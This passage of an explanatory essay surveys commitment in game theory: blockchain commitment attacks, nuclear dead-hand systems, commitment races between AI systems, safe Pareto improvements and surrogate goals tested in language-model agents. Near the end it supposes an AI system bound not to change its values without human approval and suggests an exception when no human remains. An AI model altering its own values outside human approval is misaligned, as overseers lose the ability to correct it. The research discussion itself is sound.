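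The seller makes $60 whether she carries out this attack or trades honestly, so she would have no reason to attack if she cared only about money. Landis and Schwartzbach assume instead that players are "weakly malicious", meaning that they choose whatever is worse for others when their own payoffs are equal. In this version, the attack also requires a deposit of less than $40, because otherwise the buyer would do no better by obeying than by refusing.

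The buyer is vulnerable to this attack only if he can deploy contracts. The seller submits the file before he decides whether to dispute it, so by then she has nothing left to threaten him with. She can make him dispute the correct file only if he can commit to doing so before she submits it.

Schwartzbach proposed the second mechanism in 2021. When the buyer disputes a delivery, the seller can either give in or add a deposit and have an outside arbitrator decide who was honest. Suppose the price and each deposit are $60 and the arbitrator is wrong 10 percent of the time. A seller who delivered honestly but forced the buyer to dispute would gain $60 nine times out of ten and lose $60 the tenth time. Her average gain would be $48, less than the $60 from an undisputed sale, so she has no reason to force a dispute. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this mechanism is resilient whichever side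 commits first.

### Taking over an auction

*Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an attack in which the attacker profits. A block has room for a limited number of transactions, so users offer tips to the miner who assembles it, and the miner includes the transactions with the highest tips. Ethereum also charges a base fee, which the system destroys, but users still compete through tips when blocks are full.

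Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each want to place one transaction in a block with room for two. A place is worth $6 to Ann, $8 to Bob and $10 to Carol, and all three know these values. In an ordinary auction, Bob and Carol each bid slightly more than $6 to keep Ann out.

Carol can do better by committing first. Her contract bids two cents if Ann and Bob have both deployed contracts that bid one cent, and otherwise makes her usual bid of just over $6. If they comply, Carol is sure of a place and the miner chooses between Ann and Bob at random. The table leaves out the cents.

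| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Carol's contract | 3 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

Ann and Bob both prefer the lottery, so they comply, and the miner loses almost everything. If they refused, Carol would only do what she would have done anyway, so in Schelling's terms her contract is closer to a warning than a threat.

Ann could make a real threat by committing to bid just over $8 unless the others bid one cent. Carrying out this threat would cost her $2 more than the place is worth to her, but Bob would lose his place and Carol would have to pay more than $8 for hers. Both do better accepting an even chance of a free place, so Ann never has to make the expensive bid.

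Carol's contract fails if a place is worth far more to some users than to others. If a place were worth $13 to Bob and $15 to Carol, Bob would make $7 in the auction but expect only $6.50 from the lottery. With more users and places, the leader can deal with users like Bob by guaranteeing a few of them a place. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the attack almost always works at certain levels of congestion if there are many transactions and their values follow a uniform or Pareto distribution.

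One practical obstacle is that deploying the contract is itself a transaction that needs a place in a block. An attacker could spread the cost of deployment over many blocks by reusing the contract, or deploy it on a cheaper blockchain.

### A seller who takes the buyer's whole gain

Contracts can also remove the protection that competition gives a buyer. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) studies users who trade currencies on a blockchain. A miner can profit from a user's trade by placing her own trades just before and after it, which gives the user a worse price. Users can limit how bad a price they will accept, so if one miner demands too much, they can wait for another.

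In the model, the miners are popsicle sellers along a boardwalk. Suppose a popsicle is worth $10 to a buyer, and waiting reduces his gain by 10 percent for each seller he passes. Without contracts, the first seller can charge no more than $1. At that price the buyer gains $9, the same as if he walked on to a second seller who gave popsicles away.

If everyone can deploy contracts and the first seller commits before the others, she can use this one:

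1. If any other seller commits to a price below $10, she gives her popsicles away.
2. If all the others charge $10 and the buyer has committed to buying from her and making a side payment of $10, she charges him nothing more.
3. Otherwise, she charges $10.

A rival who charges less sells nothing, because the buyer can get a free popsicle from the first seller, so the rivals have nothing to lose by charging $10. Once they all do, the buyer gains nothing wherever he buys, so he may as well comply, and he pays $10 instead of $1.

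This equilibrium depends on ties, because the buyer and the other sellers get nothing whether they comply or not. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that the first seller could break the ties with a small discount for the buyer and small payments to her rivals, as long as there aren't too many of them. They prove that such an equilibrium exists but don't prove that it is unique.

They consider the attack infeasible today, partly because most blockchains support only a limited set of instructions, and say they want to draw attention to it while it is still theoretical. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024) also describes earlier contract attacks as theoretical. It adds one in which the people who supply currency to an automated exchange use a "Grim Forker" contract against those who set its fees. The evidence for all these attacks comes from models and proofs, not recorded incidents.

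The closest real case that Landis and Schwartzbach mention is ransomware, a program that typically encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Ransomware does its damage before the victim can respond, so he has to judge whether the attacker will keep her promise to restore the files, not whether she will carry out the threat.

### Automatic nuclear retaliation

Governments faced the problem of the coin game long before smart contracts. Retaliation can't save a country that a nuclear strike has already destroyed, so an attacker might doubt that anyone would order it. Britain's letters of last resort address this by giving submarine commanders their orders in advance.

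Landis and Schwartzbach use the letters to show how much changes when commitments can depend on one another. They imagine spies telling a new prime minister that the enemy will read her letter and has ordered its submarines to strike if the letter calls for retaliation. She must then either order retaliation and bring on the attack, or forbid it and leave the country without a deterrent. If she had committed first, she could have announced that Britain would attack unless the enemy ordered its own submarines not to retaliate. The enemy would have complied, and neither side would have fired.

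Because the real letters are secret, an enemy can only estimate the chance that they order retaliation. If the harm to him from retaliation would be 20 times his gain from attacking, a chance above 5 percent is enough to deter him. A prime minister who thinks retaliation is pointless can therefore forbid it and still benefit from the enemy's doubt. But ordering retaliation adds no deterrence, because the enemy can't see the order.

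The Soviet Union built a more automatic system, Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand. It entered service in the mid-1980s. Once leaders had activated it in a crisis, it monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If both occurred, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a protected bunker, who could send up rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Unlike the device in the coin game, Perimeter still needed the crew to act.

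The Soviet government didn't announce Perimeter, and Western readers learned about it only in the early 1990s. A device can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. But Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later explained that it was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If they knew retaliation was assured, they could wait to see whether a warning of attack was false instead of launching at once. A secret commitment can serve this purpose because the people it is meant to restrain know about it.

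### When the target or an ally commits first

Player 2 keeps his coin if he commits before player 1. The same defence works in the fee auction, where Landis and Schwartzbach note that the attack fails if enough users have already committed to refusing. If users commit after the attacker does, they are too late, because her contract will carry out the threat regardless. Both sides therefore want to commit first, which can lead to a commitment race.

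An ally can sometimes protect the target. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with a game in which the attacker first decides whether the ally or the target gets to move. The ally can help or stand aside, and the target can resist or yield. The table ranks the outcomes for each player, with 4 as the best.

| | Attacker | Target | Ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally moves and helps | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ally moves and stands aside | 1 | 1 | 3 |
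| Target moves and resists | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Target moves and yields | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without contracts, the attacker lets the target move, and the target resists. Suppose instead that the attacker first commits to a contract that lets the ally move unless the target has bound himself to yield. The ally would stand aside, which is the worst outcome for the target, so the target binds himself to yield.

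If the ally can commit before the attacker, she can promise to help whenever the attacker makes this threat. The target would then refuse to yield, and the attacker would get 2 instead of 3, so the attacker doesn't make the threat. If the ally commits last, her promise doesn't deter the attacker, because the other contracts are already fixed and she would rather stand aside than help if the target has refused.

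Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that if a game is vulnerable when some players can commit, letting one more player commit after them never makes it resilient. Defenders therefore gain little from being able to write contracts if attackers can always write theirs first.

### When the threat doesn't reach the target

A threat has no effect on a target who doesn't know about it, which is why player 2 in the coin game might choose not to observe player 1's device. An attacker who wants to threaten thousands of strangers at once also needs a way to tell them.

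*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) examines this kind of threat. Every 12 seconds, one Ethereum validator proposes a block and a committee of other validators votes on it. Part of the committee's reward depends on the next proposer including their votes in her block. If she wants to remove the latest block from the chain so she can take its most profitable transactions, she can threaten to include only votes for the block before it.

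The attack succeeds if less than 40 percent of the committee votes for the latest block. The reward goes only to voters who comply, and only if the attack succeeds. A voter who cares only about this reward therefore never loses by complying, but there are also equilibria in which enough voters refuse for the attack to fail.

A proposer who will also control a later block can make a stronger threat by announcing that she will exclude the later votes of anyone who refuses now. Each voter has a 1 in 32 chance of being on the committee whose votes go into that block, so refusing is costly even if the first attack fails. Sarenche and colleagues prove that the attack then succeeds in equilibrium. They estimate that replacing one block would earn the proposer about €170 extra, 56 percent more than the usual reward.

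The voters must learn of the threat before they vote. Sarenche and colleagues suggest that attackers could deliver it by extending "mev boost", a program that more than 90 percent of Ethereum validators already run. Validators who don't install the extension would vote as usual, and enough of them would make the attack fail.

### When the target doubts the contract

The Ethereum voters also have a reason not to believe the threat. The proposer earns a fee for each correct vote she includes, so once the votes are in, she would lose money by leaving any out. Sarenche and colleagues propose the remedy Schelling described for the coin game, a forfeit larger than the temptation. The proposer puts a deposit worth more than the fees into a public contract, which destroys the deposit if she breaks her word. She may not need new money, because some services let validators use their existing Ethereum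 deposit as security for other commitments.

A small doubt about whether the device will work may not protect the target. Suppose the disaster in the coin game gives each player a payoff of −10, and player 2 thinks the device will work with probability q. His expected payoff from keeping the coin is (1 − q) − 10q, or 1 − 11q, so he should hand it over if q is above one eleventh, or about 9 percent. If he thinks the probability is lower and keeps the coin, the disaster happens if the device works.

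Even a contract that works as written may not be final. In June 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and took ether then worth about $60 million. The Ethereum community changed the blockchain's software to undo the damage, and those who disagreed continued the old version as Ethereum Classic. The target of a threat that would harm enough people might hope for a similar rescue but couldn't count on it, since the community would have to agree and act in time.

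A bribe held in a contract leaves less room for doubt than a threat, because the target can see the money beforehand. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) object that the targets of the attacks on Ethereum's voters still have to trust the attacker. They wrote and tested contracts that hold a bribe and pay it automatically to validators who prove that they voted as the briber asked. By their estimate, a briber who proposes two blocks in a row could remove the preceding block for less than 0.09 ether, about $334, if enough validators are willing to take bribes. However, a briber has to pay when the offer works, while someone whose threat works only has to spend what it takes to make the threat credible.

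## Incompatible and mistaken commitments, and ways to limit the damage

In the coin game, whichever player commits first gets the coin, so both have a reason to hurry. In a commitment race, each side binds itself before it can see what the other has done, and often before it has thought enough about what to commit to. Both can end up worse off than if neither had been able to commit.

The standard example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

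| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If player 1 locks her steering wheel and player 2 sees her do it, he swerves and she gets 5. If both lock their wheels before either can see that the other has done so, they crash and each gets −9.

Suppose player 1 thinks there is a probability q that player 2 has already locked his wheel, and that if he hasn't, he will swerve when he sees her lock hers. Locking hers then gives her 5 if he swerves and −9 if they crash, an average of 5 − 14q. Leaving it unlocked gives her 1 if he has locked his and 3 if both swerve, an average of 3 − 2q. Locking is better whenever q is below one sixth. If both drivers think the probability is that low, both will lock their wheels and crash.

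Player 1 also has a reason to commit before she investigates player 2, because if she learned that he had already committed, her best reply would be to swerve. But committing early means choosing a commitment when she knows least. This is more dangerous for an AI system that can bind itself just by changing its own code.

Even commitments against bullying can conflict. Suppose two AI systems share the proceeds of a project, and each has bound itself to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One of them paid 70 percent of the costs and thinks 70 percent is fair, while the other thinks an equal split is fair. Each treats the other's honest demand as bullying, so each punishes the other.

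### Two demands for 60 percent

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* sets out how the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to work on such conflicts. In his example, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a disputed resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in the demand during that delay, they discover too late that their demands total 120 percent.

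DiGiovanni doubts that letting each system drop its demand when the other has made an incompatible one would solve the problem, because each might expect the other to exploit its willingness to back down. Suppose the systems get 50 percent each if both demands are revocable and nothing if both are firm. If only one demand is firm, the system making it gets 60 percent and the other gets 40. Each system then does better with a firm demand if the other's is revocable (60 percent instead of 50), and with a revocable demand if the other's is firm (40 percent instead of nothing). Choosing between them is another game of Chicken, so the race to commit moves to this earlier choice. A service that kept all commitments provisional until both sides had seen them would help only if neither side could bind itself elsewhere first.

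A system can also discourage excessive demands by sometimes refusing them. If it thinks an equal split is fair, it can accept a demand for 60 percent with a probability slightly below five sixths and otherwise leave both with nothing. The other system can then expect slightly less than 50 percent from that demand, so it does better to ask for half. This works even for a system that moves second, as long as the other believes it will sometimes choose nothing over 40 percent. But if the other system sincerely thinks 60 percent is fair, they will still fail to agree about one time in six.

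### Mistakes that nobody can correct

An owner who can't revoke a commitment can't correct it either. Her program will carry out its instructions even if she wrote them badly, the situation has changed, or a sensor has given a false reading.

In the coin game, suppose the disaster gives each player −10 and the device goes off by mistake with probability e after player 2 has handed over the coin. Player 1 then expects 1 − 11e from installing the device, so she gains as long as e is below about 9 percent. If e is 5 percent, she expects 0.45. Player 2 still hands over the coin, because keeping it would mean certain disaster, but he expects −0.5 instead of the 1 he would have without the device. Player 1 therefore decides whether to take a risk that also falls on player 2.

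A human who can stop the program reduces this risk but weakens the commitment. The crew of the Soviet Perimeter system might have recognized a false alarm, but they might also have refused to retaliate after a real attack. An exception for errors also weakens the commitment if the other side can fake an error or argue that one has occurred.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The drivers could avoid a crash by agreeing in advance to toss a coin for who dares and who swerves. This agreement is worth an average of 3 to each. But if both are confident that the other will swerve, each expects to get 5 by daring and refuses the coin toss. No agreement could give them 5 each, because no outcome of the game is worth more than 6 in total. The drivers may also exaggerate their confidence, since a driver who admits that she expects to swerve weakens her bargaining position.

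Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced a type of agreement that doesn't require the players to settle who would have won. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off however they would have played the original. It rests on two assumptions about how people play games:

1. Nobody plays a strictly dominated action, and removing one doesn't change how the players choose among the rest. Removing one action may make another dominated, so the analyst repeats this step until no dominated actions remain.
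2. Players behave the same way in two games with the same structure. Two games have the same structure if renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs turns one into the other. Rescaling means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

If the new game has the same structure as the old one and each outcome is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome in the old game, the players can agree to switch without agreeing on how the old game would have ended. A driver who expected to win the old game should expect to win the new one too.

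In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the players send representatives and agree to give them goals that differ from the players' own. Each side then has to verify the goals of the other's representative. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that this seems impossible when people make the decisions in their heads. They designed improvements that players can carry out themselves by making promises that others can check afterwards.

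### A dispute over a seaway

In the main example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Most of it was previously unclaimed, but each country's established territory includes one end. Each country can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either by announcing its claim or by sending its navy.

| | Whole, announce | Whole, navy | Part, announce | Part, navy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
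| **Whole, announce** | 2, 2 | −1, 8 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Whole, navy** | 8, −1 | −100, −100 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **Part, announce** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Part, navy** | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Announcing a claim to the disputed part is better than either way of claiming the whole, whatever the other country does, so by the first assumption only the four bottom-right cells matter. These form a game of Chicken. If each country expects to get 5 by sending its navy while the other only makes an announcement, no agreement can give both 5, because the highest total in the table is 7.

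They can instead settle the dispute with a token game. Each country secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The words matter only because the countries have bound themselves to respond to each combination in a particular way.

| What they write | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | With probability 0.2, both announce claims to the disputed part. Otherwise both claim the whole seaway, and a coin toss decides which one sends its navy |
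| Only country 1 "navy" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Both claim the whole seaway. Country 1 sends its navy with probability two thirds, and otherwise country 2 does |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | They toss a coin. Both announce claims to the disputed part, or both send navies to it |

If only country 2 writes "navy", the second row applies with the countries swapped. Every new payoff equals 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the token game has the same structure as the original. (The 2025 version of the paper lists −5.5 for the worst outcome, but this formula gives −4.) Under the second assumption, each country writes down what it would otherwise have done. Whatever those choices are, neither country loses, and each gains unless it would have received 5 anyway.

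The gains come partly from outcomes that the countries would never reach on their own. When only one country sends its navy, the two get 7 in total if both claim the whole seaway, and 5 if both claim only the disputed part. Once the papers are on the table, each country may want to back out and claim only the disputed part, so both must be bound to the result. Public random draws let others check that they comply.

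War is still possible with the token game, but half as likely as in the original game's mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each country sends its navy with probability 3/13, so they fight about 5.3 percent of the time and each has an expected payoff of about 1.5. With the token game, each country's expected payoff is about 2.9.

### When such improvements exist

No token game helps in ordinary Chicken. Neither driver can improve on the outcomes worth 5 and 1 without making the other worse off, so the new game must leave both numbers unchanged for each driver. A rescaling that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so each driver would still lose 9 in a crash. This problem doesn't arise in the seaway dispute because the countries have additional actions that they wouldn't otherwise use.

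Sauerberg and Oesterheld also find that players in some games can achieve a safe Pareto improvement by giving up actions, as in disarmament games, but that working out which actions to give up is hard. Even checking a proposal to remove just one action is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Computer scientists know no fast general method for comparing networks in this way, although they doubt that it is as hard as the NP-complete problems.

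| What the players can commit to | Difficulty of finding out whether an improvement exists |
|---|---|
| Giving up actions | NP-complete, even if only one of two players gives up any |
| A token game with random draws | Easy |
| A token game without random draws | Easy for any fixed number of players |
| One player changing what she would have done | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| All players changing what they would have done | Easy |

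The last two rows assume that players can credibly reveal how they would have played. If both drivers can do this, they can agree to swerve whenever they would otherwise have crashed, without rescaling anything. Such an agreement exists whenever the original game might end in an outcome that the players could jointly improve. Proving what one would have done is difficult, but it is easier for someone who had publicly planned to follow a recommendation in a forthcoming paper, for example.

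In their later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that improvements are possible in many more games if players can pay each other. Suppose that in Chicken, player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 when she dares and he swerves. That outcome now has the highest total payoff, 7, while the opposite outcome still totals 6. The players can agree to a token game in which each payoff v of player 1 becomes 0.8v + 1.2 and player 2's payoffs stay the same. If he dares and she swerves in the token game, she gets 2 instead of 1. The players produce this result in the real game by having her dare while he swerves, for payoffs of 6 and 1, and then having her pay him 4, which leaves her with 2 and him with 5.

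In symmetric Chicken, the drivers need an outsider, to whom they sell a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare" in a token game and nothing otherwise. If both write it, they really swerve, get 3 each, and pay the holder 12 each. This leaves each driver with −9, as a crash would, but the holder gains the 24 that a crash would have destroyed. An outsider who thinks each driver dares one sixth of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, should be willing to pay up to two thirds for the contract. At that price, each driver receives one third whatever happens. If they do play that equilibrium, this raises each driver's expected payoff from 8/3 to 3.

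The drivers must not be able to raise the price by committing to dangerous behaviour before the sale, and the buyer must have no influence on how they play. They must also be able to pay. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that money can compensate for any payoff and that no budget runs out, which is more plausible for companies in a commercial dispute than for countries facing a war.

In tests on 50,000 two-player games with random payoffs for each size from three to nine actions per player, token games with payments made improvements possible much more often than any earlier method. As with Conitzer's random games, the results may not carry over to real conflicts.

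### Surrogate goals

A player who expects threats can give her representative an additional goal that attracts those threats. Tobias Baumann proposed such surrogate goals in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dispute between two businesses. Alice could tell Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. But Bob has told his agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. She can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

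Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300, the advertisements would cost him $500, and his agent gives in 70 percent of the time. Without the surrogate goal, he loses $360 on average: $210 from giving in and $150 from the advertisements. If Alice threatens to burn money instead, he loses only the $210. Alice still gets her way 70 percent of the time and spends $100 the rest of the time, so she has no reason to object. If Bob had ordered his agent never to give in, Alice would have been worse off, and she might have tried to commit before he did.

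Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both work equally well. Bob can give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against his business. DiGiovanni describes a version in which the agent treats a harmless threat as seriously as a real one that would be slightly worse for the threatener. Alice must also believe that the agent has the new goal, or she will threaten what Bob really cares about.

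Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. Depending on the version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn its own money. A model passed if it gave in to the threat to burn money as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one.

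Explaining the surrogate goal to a model worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, and so did a procedure with three separate requests. In the first, the model judges whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario in the second request, replacing that threat with the corresponding ordinary one. In the third, the model makes a decision about the rewritten scenario. This last request doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't dismiss the threat as harmless. The procedure also had the fewest side effects, because it leaves scenarios without a threat to burn money unchanged. Training and simple instructions sometimes considerably changed the models' behaviour in other situations.

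The tests used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, which newer models have far surpassed. The instructions also partly determined how the models ordinarily responded to threats. In preliminary tests, some models never gave in, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues wrote instructions to prevent this. The experiment examined only the target's side, so it doesn't show whether a threatener would trust the agent and choose the harmless threat.

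### Renegotiation after a clash

Players who submit programs can also keep their demands and change only what happens if those demands are incompatible. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call this renegotiation in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). A renegotiation program first does what its owner's original program would have done. If this leads to a conflict and the other side is also using a renegotiation program, each program proposes outcomes that would be better for both sides. If the proposals match, the programs carry out the matching outcome. Otherwise, the conflict goes ahead.

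In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values they will give a more powerful successor. One demands that half of these values be its own. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less. Under their original programs, the device goes off. If their programs allow renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose to fight for control without the device. One still loses, but both prefer the fight to the doomsday device. They could do better by simulating a war and accepting the result. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent.

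DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under certain conditions, each player will choose to renegotiate and will end up no worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demand. If two systems each demand 60 percent of a resource, giving in would leave either with 40 percent. Renegotiation therefore guarantees each at least 40 percent, so the conflict can destroy at most a fifth of the resource.

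### Why agents might still refuse

An agent may have a better option than a safe Pareto improvement. In the seaway dispute, a country gets at most 5 from the token game, and it could also get 5 by visibly sending its navy first. The proof shows that the token game is better than the original game, but it doesn't compare the token game with every other commitment a country could make. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements.

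Renegotiation is a partial answer because players can add it to any program, however aggressive. A country whose program sends the navy first can also include a clause that takes effect only if the other country has done the same.

The proof that players will choose to renegotiate depends on further conditions. Players must choose their programs independently, although DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that this may not be necessary. They must also be able to check how the other program would have responded to different programs. Finally, they must not expect players who refuse to renegotiate to bargain harder against those who are willing. DiGiovanni defends this last assumption by arguing that a player can limit a compromise offer to opponents who don't bargain harder against renegotiators, so bargaining harder would forfeit the compromise. But an opponent might ignore the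 details of the offer and treat any willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness.

Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. The drivers could prefer different token games, just as they prefer different outcomes in Chicken. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make this disagreement worse, because they let players shift gains from one to the other. Players can reduce the problem by offering a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one, as long as none gives the other side more than complete surrender would have.

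### Whether cheaper conflict leads to higher demands

Players who expect a mild conflict may demand more, just as people with fire insurance may take less care with candles. With renegotiation, a system that demands 60 percent gets at least 40 percent even if the other system also demands 60. This is no worse than giving in, so the system has little reason to moderate its demand. If both systems reason this way, they will make incompatible demands more often, which could offset some of the benefit of renegotiation.

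The obvious remedy is to renegotiate only with opponents who haven't raised their demands, but it isn't clear what counts as raising them. DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards. Under participation independence, a system makes the same demand whether or not its opponent agrees to renegotiate. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that its opponent would refuse.

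Suppose a system demands 60 percent whatever its opponent does, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known that the opponent wouldn't renegotiate. It meets the first standard but not the second. The opponent loses nothing by agreeing to renegotiate, since the demand is 60 percent either way. Yet the prospect of renegotiation has already raised the demand, and if the opponent refuses to renegotiate, the higher demand makes full conflict more likely. Researchers disagree about whether the first standard is enough.

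### Whether improvements must come before other commitments

The stricter standard affects when surrogate goals should be adopted. Suppose Bob first decides which demands his agent should refuse, knowing he will later give it a surrogate goal. He expects Alice to burn only her own money, so he might as well tell the agent to refuse everything. Alice would then have no reason to accept the arrangement. If Bob gives the agent the surrogate goal first and lets it decide which demands to refuse, the agent will weigh burnt money as heavily as an attack on the business, and won't refuse more demands just because Bob is safe. If others insist on this order, a company or government that makes its bargaining commitments first may lose the chance to use surrogate goals later.

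The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or early AI systems could rule them out by accident. It plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and to study when agents would accept safe Pareto improvements. It also hopes to hand some of the research to AI systems, although DiGiovanni says current models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

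Even a sensible safety rule could prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests the developers could allow an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available.

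## Effects on social welfare

A safe Pareto improvement must leave every player at least as well off. Most commitments don't guarantee this, because a player who binds herself is trying to raise her own payoff. Social welfare, the sum of payoffs, is one way to judge the overall effect. The sum can include just the players or also outsiders affected by their choices. Adding payoffs makes sense only if they share a common scale, such as money.

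### When one player commits

In Conitzer's two-by-two game, the leader's commitment to Down raises the players' total payoff from 2 to 3 and leaves neither player worse off. If the leader instead commits to an even mixture of Up and Down, the total is again 3, but the follower's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.5. The follower can guarantee himself 0.5 by tossing a coin between Left and Right, so no commitment could reduce his payoff further.

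Whether a commitment raises or lowers welfare can depend on whether outsiders are counted. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 1 − Q, where Q is their total output. A firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x(1 − x − y), so its best reply is to produce (1 − y)/2. If both firms choose at once, each produces 1/3. If one firm commits to x first, it knows that its rival will produce (1 − x)/2, so it earns x(1 − x)/2, which is highest at x = 1/2. The rival then produces 1/4.

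Buyers gain the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay, which is Q²/2 in this market. The table adds two cases in which both firms commit.

| | Outputs | Price | Profits | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9, 1/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| One firm commits first | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8, 1/16 | 9/32 | 15/32 |
| Both commit to 1/2, each expecting to be first | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
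| Both bind themselves to share a monopoly | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |

When one firm commits first, joint profit falls from 2/9 (about 0.22) to 3/16 (about 0.19), because the leader gains less than the follower loses. But buyers gain more from the lower price than the firms lose, so total welfare, which counts both firms and buyers, rises from 4/9 (about 0.44) to 15/32 (about 0.47). The third row shows a commitment race that ends in a collision. Total welfare is highest in this case because buyers get the product free, though the firms do worst.

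### Leading and following

The follower in this market earns 1/16, less than the 1/9 it would earn if both firms chose at once. In some other markets, the follower earns more than the leader. Suppose two firms choose prices, and each sells 10 − p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Customers buy 20 units in total at any prices. If both firms choose at once, each charges 10 and earns 100. If one commits first, it charges 15 and the other charges 12.5. The leader then earns 112.5 and the follower 156.25.

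In *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, von Stengel (2010) proved that in a broad class of duopoly games, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than in simultaneous play. The result applies to symmetric games with a single symmetric equilibrium, where a player's payoff from the best reply either always rises or always falls as the opponent's choice increases. As von Stengel (2003) noted in an earlier version, this makes it difficult to settle who moves when, since both firms want to commit first when they choose quantities, and each prefers the other to commit first when they choose prices.

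Commitment also affects buyers differently in the two markets. When one firm commits to a price, both prices rise, and customers pay 268.75 for the 20 units that used to cost them 200. The extra 68.75 all goes to the firms' joint profit, but some customers end up with the firm they like less, so the combined welfare of firms and buyers falls. Whether one-sided commitment is good for society therefore depends on what the leader commits to, even between the same two firms.

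### What conditional commitments make possible

A single leader usually has one best commitment. If both players can make commitments that depend on each other's, far more results are possible. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves that for every two-player game with finitely many strategies, one set of commitment devices can support every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what that player can guarantee. A pair is feasible if an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, produces it. The devices are voluntary, since either player can still play the original game without committing.

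A lawyer is a simple device of this kind. Suppose two people in a divorce face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everybody else, while tough lawyers are always aggressive. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, so both people do it, and their lawyers cooperate.

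The general proof uses a more elaborate device:

1. Each player submits a lottery over the outcomes of the game, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action.
2. If the two lotteries are identical, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to draw an outcome. Both devices then play their part in it.
3. If the lotteries differ, or if either player has opted out, both play their fallback actions.

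If player 1 picks her number completely at random, the result in step 2 is completely random whatever player 2 picks, so he can't bias it. She also chooses a fallback that limits him to the payoff he can guarantee himself, so he gains nothing by submitting a different lottery.

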